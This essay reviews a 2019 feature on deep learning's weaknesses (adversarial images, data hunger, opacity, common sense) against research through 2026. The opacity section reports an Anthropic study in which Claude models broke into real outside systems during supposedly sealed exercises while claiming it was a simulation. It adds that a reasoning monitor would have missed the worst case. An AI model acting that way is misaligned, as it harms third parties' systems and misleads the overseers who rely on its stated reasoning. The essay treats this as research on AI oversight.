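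The agreement between people and the network is weaker than it appears. In a test with 48 possible labels, Zhou and Firestone reported that around 90 per cent of people beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people matched the network on only about 10 per cent of the images, compared with the 2 per cent expected from guessing. They also ran a new experiment in which the other choices shared the image's obvious features. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement in this experiment was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

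So people seem to pick up some of the same cues as the network without finding them decisive. The banana is a less impressive example than the panda, because the sticker does resemble a toaster and the one-label rule explains much of the error. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, though they thought the limits of human eyesight might be the reason. Hinton's case is stronger if it rests on changes that people can't see.

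### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked pictures as well as ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits in 2014, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but photographs have proved much harder to defend.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of 186 entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, with that of ordinary classifiers. The attacks may change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255 on ImageNet, and by up to 8 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes.

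| Test set | Most robust network, under attack | Same network, ordinary pictures | Best ordinary network, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |

The most robust ImageNet network therefore gets more than a third of attacked photographs wrong, and making it robust also led to more mistakes on normal ones. Part of the gap in accuracy on normal photographs exists because the best ordinary networks have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet networks with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on normal photographs. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

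These figures cover only small changes. They exclude stickers, which change a few pixels a great deal, and Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defences against small changes might not stop stickers. Researchers have also broken more than 50 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that many methods for comparing attacks are unreliable. RobustBench reduces the problem by running the same strong set of attacks on every entry.

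A network with a better score would not necessarily categorise images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for instance, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time, but each of the four classifiers matched people only about half the time.

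Since the two classifiers always disagreed, their average had to be 50 per cent. A classifier could still have matched people far better than its rivals, but none did. The test was also deliberately harsh, because the pictures targeted those classifiers. On the same pictures, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of the 17 were closer to human judgement. This is good evidence for Hinton's second thoughts. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to its training pictures, but the network can still draw boundaries between categories in strange places elsewhere.

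No single score captures the robustness of general models that take both images and text. Such a model isn't limited to one label, so it can answer that a banana is lying next to a colourful sticker, but changes nobody can see may still fool it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that even robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved, and that the move to large language models has made security harder to define and measure. Researchers can count a classifier's wrong labels, but they have to judge whether each free-form answer is harmful, and the company may update the model before anyone else can repeat the test.

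## Data hunger, opacity and missing common sense in the 2019 feature

After the banana example, Waldrop's feature describes three more drawbacks of deep learning, with a different scientist illustrating each. Deep learning needs too many examples, its decisions are hard to explain, and it has no common sense. Waldrop, without quoting anyone, calls the third perhaps the most important. *On the Limits of Deep Learning* reprints this passage too.

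### Ten thousand cows

Hinton made the complaint about data. He said a child can learn to recognise a cow without its mother saying "cow" 10,000 times. Waldrop added that deep-learning systems often need that many examples, while people generally need one or two.

This confuses the number of examples a system needs to learn one more thing, given everything it has already learned, with the total amount of data it needs when starting from nothing.

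Machines have largely caught up at learning from a few examples. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Current models do this routinely, with pictures as well as text.

Language models still learn from vastly more words than children do. A child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, while developers routinely train even open-source language models on trillions. A model trained on one trillion words has received at least 25,000 times as many words as the child.

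Frank's study also complicates Hinton's example. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. This doesn't refute Hinton, because saying a word is harder than recognising a cow, but children seem to get better at learning from one or two examples.

To measure the improvement, Frank used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say. In the model that fitted best, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

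(age)^κ

If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by 20 per cent between 20 and 24 months. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the lowest estimate, the odds rise almost sevenfold over that period.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, and their κ stayed around 1. This agrees with the usual "scaling law" for language models:

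L = E + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data, and B and β are constants. E is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because language is never fully predictable. If β is 0.28, as DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022, each halving of the avoidable part of the error takes about twelve times as much data. The models' proportional return on extra data stays the same, while the children's increases.

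The result rests on a statistical fit rather than an experiment on children, and the models used an old design, GPT-2. Children also get much more than words. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of videos from individual children's daily lives. With more text, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but they gained less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. One plausible reason is that the transcripts left out what the children could see.

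### Learning to learn

One remedy in the feature, metalearning, was meant to reduce the first kind of need for data by having networks learn how to learn. Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published work on it in 2018.

A game once used with monkeys shows the idea. The player sees two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earns a reward, and chooses between them six times before a new pair appears. The first choice is a guess, but a player who understands the game gets the other five right. Botvinick's group trained a network on many such pairs, slowly adjusting its weights, and then froze the weights. The network could still quickly learn which picture to choose in a new pair, because the training had taught it to use its activity, the changing numbers it carried over from one choice to the next.

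*Neural networks that overcome classic challenges* (2024) argues that this kind of practice helps networks meet several long-standing criticisms of them as models of human thought. The idea is now widespread in AI, though mostly through a different kind of training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a huge variety of text rather than on a carefully arranged series of games. That text includes countless small tasks, such as continuing a list of translations after seeing the first few. OpenAI described the resulting ability as metalearning. But as Frank notes, it typically appears only after training on vastly more data than a child receives, so developers reduced the number of examples a model needs for a new task by increasing the total amount of training data.

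### The refused loan

The feature's example of opacity came from David Cox, a computational neuroscientist who headed the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. If a bank's AI turns down a loan, Cox said, many states have laws requiring the bank to explain why, so an unexplained decision may be unacceptable even when it is right. The US federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles refused applicants to specific reasons.

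A lender can partly explain a network's decision by changing one input and running the network again. Suppose it rejects an applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $15,000, but would approve the same person with $10,000 of debt. The debt evidently made a difference. The network might also approve the applicant with the original debt and an income of $45,000, so there is no single reason for the rejection, and neither test shows how the network weighs debt against income. Still, a loan application has few inputs, and the lender can instead use a simpler model whose workings people can read.

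Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which appears to be an improvement, but the written reasoning may not be what drives the action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this problem in its Claude models. During security exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, Claude models broke into real outside systems. One model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements largely at face value, and later said it should not have.

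To test the explanation, Anthropic's researchers went back to points in the record, edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, and ran the model again. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the belief it had written down was a poor explanation of what it did. The researchers also examined activity inside the network and found only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal state. They searched the training data for the origin of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

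That is much more than anyone could have learned about a network in 2019, but it took a dedicated investigation of a few incidents, which a bank can't do for every loan. Opacity also weakens supervision. One of the programs Anthropic tested for monitoring its models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real.

### Sofas and chairs

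Waldrop wrote that deep-learning systems may recognise patterns in pixels, but they "can't understand what the patterns mean, much less reason about them". He followed this with a more cautious comment about common sense from Greg Wayne, a DeepMind researcher, who said it wasn't clear to him that the systems of the time "would be able to see that sofas and chairs are for sitting".

General models that take pictures and text now handle Wayne's example easily. They can describe what a sofa is for, and they usually identify when a particular one is too small for three people or has a cat asleep on it. Whether they understand the sofa depends partly on what "understand" means. The feature's two remaining remedies tried to help networks represent objects and space better, but neither became the main way to get models to handle examples like Wayne's.

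DeepMind designed the Generative Query Network, published in 2018, to learn about scenes without anyone labelling them. It had two parts. The first took a few pictures of a room, each with the position of the camera, turned each one into a list of numbers, and added the lists together into one description. The second took that description and a new camera position, and drew what the camera would see from there. DeepMind trained the two together, using errors in the drawing to improve the description as well. If a red ball stood behind a box in one view, the first part had to record roughly where the ball was, or the second would leave it out when the camera moved round.

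The training scenes were simple and computer-generated. From 2020 a different method, the neural radiance field, produced far sharper new views of real places, typically by fitting a separate small network to each scene. The original network is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still pursue its broader aim with "world models" such as DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025), which generates video environments that a user can move around in.

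Graph networks have done better. Battaglia and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, wanted networks that could handle new combinations of familiar things, as people do when they judge whether a haphazard stack of objects will stay up. Their proposal was to build objects and relations into the design. Each object i has a list of properties vᵢ, and each relation has its own list eᵢⱼ. One round of calculation updates the relations and then the objects:

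eᵢⱼ′ = f(eᵢⱼ, vᵢ, vⱼ)

vᵢ′ = g(vᵢ, sum of the updated relations that involve i)

Training determines the functions f and g.

In a simple example, three balls, A, B and C, sit in a row at positions 0, 1 and 3. Springs that are 1 unit long at rest join A to B and B to C. The balls are the objects and the springs are the relations. From the positions of each spring's two balls, f should compute that the first spring is at rest and the second is stretched by 1. Then g adds up the pulls on each ball, so B moves right, C moves left and A stays put. In the next round A starts to move too, because B has stretched the first spring. The same f applies to every spring and the same g to every ball, so a network trained on three balls can also be run on ten. A network that takes all the positions as one fixed-length list would have no inputs for the extra balls.

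This worked well for physics. *Graph Networks as Learnable Physics Engines for Inference and Control* reports accurate predictions for eight physical systems, including versions with altered structure. GraphCast, a graph network from DeepMind, beat the leading conventional weather forecasting system on about 90 per cent of the measures in a 2023 comparison. With language models, nobody has to specify the objects and relations beforehand. Most use the transformer, a 2017 design that compares each piece of its input with many others and learns which comparisons matter. Battaglia and colleagues treated this mechanism as related to the graph network, so part of their idea entered general models, but without the explicit list of objects.

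### Proofs and office work in 2026

The strongest evidence against Waldrop's "much less reason" comes from mathematics. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. Imagine a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of them is in the named position. Can the switches be set so that every rule is satisfied? Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Researchers knew methods much faster than trying every setting, but the time these needed still grew exponentially in the worst case. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable,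 and that for n switches the time must grow at least as fast as

2^(δn)

for some fixed δ above zero. An exponent of n/10 would be compatible with this, but an exponent of √n would not. The refutation supplies a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. It leaves the famous question of whether P equals NP open, and it offers no practical shortcut for every hard problem, as Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out.

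The system can't have been repeating an answer from its training data, since nobody had one and a large body of theory assumed the opposite. This is reasoning in any ordinary sense. Opacity was still a problem, though a milder one. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report, quotes Impagliazzo as calling the first version of the result completely unreadable. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT worked on a clearer version. But OpenAI had checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so its correctness didn't depend on anyone following the argument, whereas no equivalent program can check a decision to refuse a loan.

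Most ordinary work has no such checker either, and the results there are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours was 46 per cent in October 2026, double the 23 per cent of March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The type of work mattered even more than the length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

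These are jobs for trained specialists, so even the low figures represent far more ability than the feature's critics were discussing. They are still too low for anyone to leave the agents unsupervised. Anthropic's incidents are more worrying because the models were competent at the task but gave too little weight to signs that the people affected were real. A sensible person would have stopped to ask. If common sense includes that kind of judgement, as it usually does in everyday speech, the complaint still has some force, though it now applies to much more advanced tasks than the sofa example.

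### Were fundamentally new ideas needed?

The feature reported a common view at the time, that deep learning would need fundamentally new ideas. Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) described leading researchers who feared that deep learning had drawn effort away from other lines of work, without which AI might never match even a child's intellect. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic, was still making this argument in 2022, when he wrote in Nautilus that deep learning is at its best when rough-and-ready results are enough. He wanted to combine it with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

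Much of what followed supports the opposite view, that bigger networks and more training would be enough. GPT-3 had the same basic design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, and it was much better at learning from a few examples. Pretraining has also continued to yield gains. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Since February 2026 the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. The trend alone doesn't show how much of this is due to more computing power and how much to better methods, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress has stalled.

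After GPT-3, the deep learning pioneers Bengio, LeCun and Hinton argued in *Deep Learning for AI* that scaling alone would not cure the method's basic deficiencies. The classifier that mistook the banana could only choose from a fixed set of labels, so enlarging it would not have let it write a proof. Developers had to change what networks were trained to do, first training them to predict text and then to give answers that people preferred. From about 2024 they relied heavily on another step, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. They also let models reason at length before answering, and gave them tools such as search engines and proof checkers.

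Most of the ingredients of these ideas are older than Waldrop's article. Learning by trial and error goes back decades, and DeepMind had combined it with deep networks to play Go by 2016. Later work mainly combined existing ideas, very productively and on a scale that few people had expected. Leading systems are still deep networks trained by backpropagation, so the strong claim that the field would have to replace deep learning or rebuild it around something else has failed as a forecast about capability. The weaker claim that larger versions of the 2019 systems would not be enough was right. Marcus can also fairly point out that Lean is the sort of rule-based program he wanted to include, although it checked the refutation rather than finding it.

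The strong claim about data hunger is still defensible. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end and want new architectures. After the events of the autumn, that view looks weak as a prediction about what such models can do, but it is much harder to dismiss as a claim about how they learn. Nobody has yet trained a network on a three-year-old's 40 million words and got anything like a three-year-old's grasp of the world.
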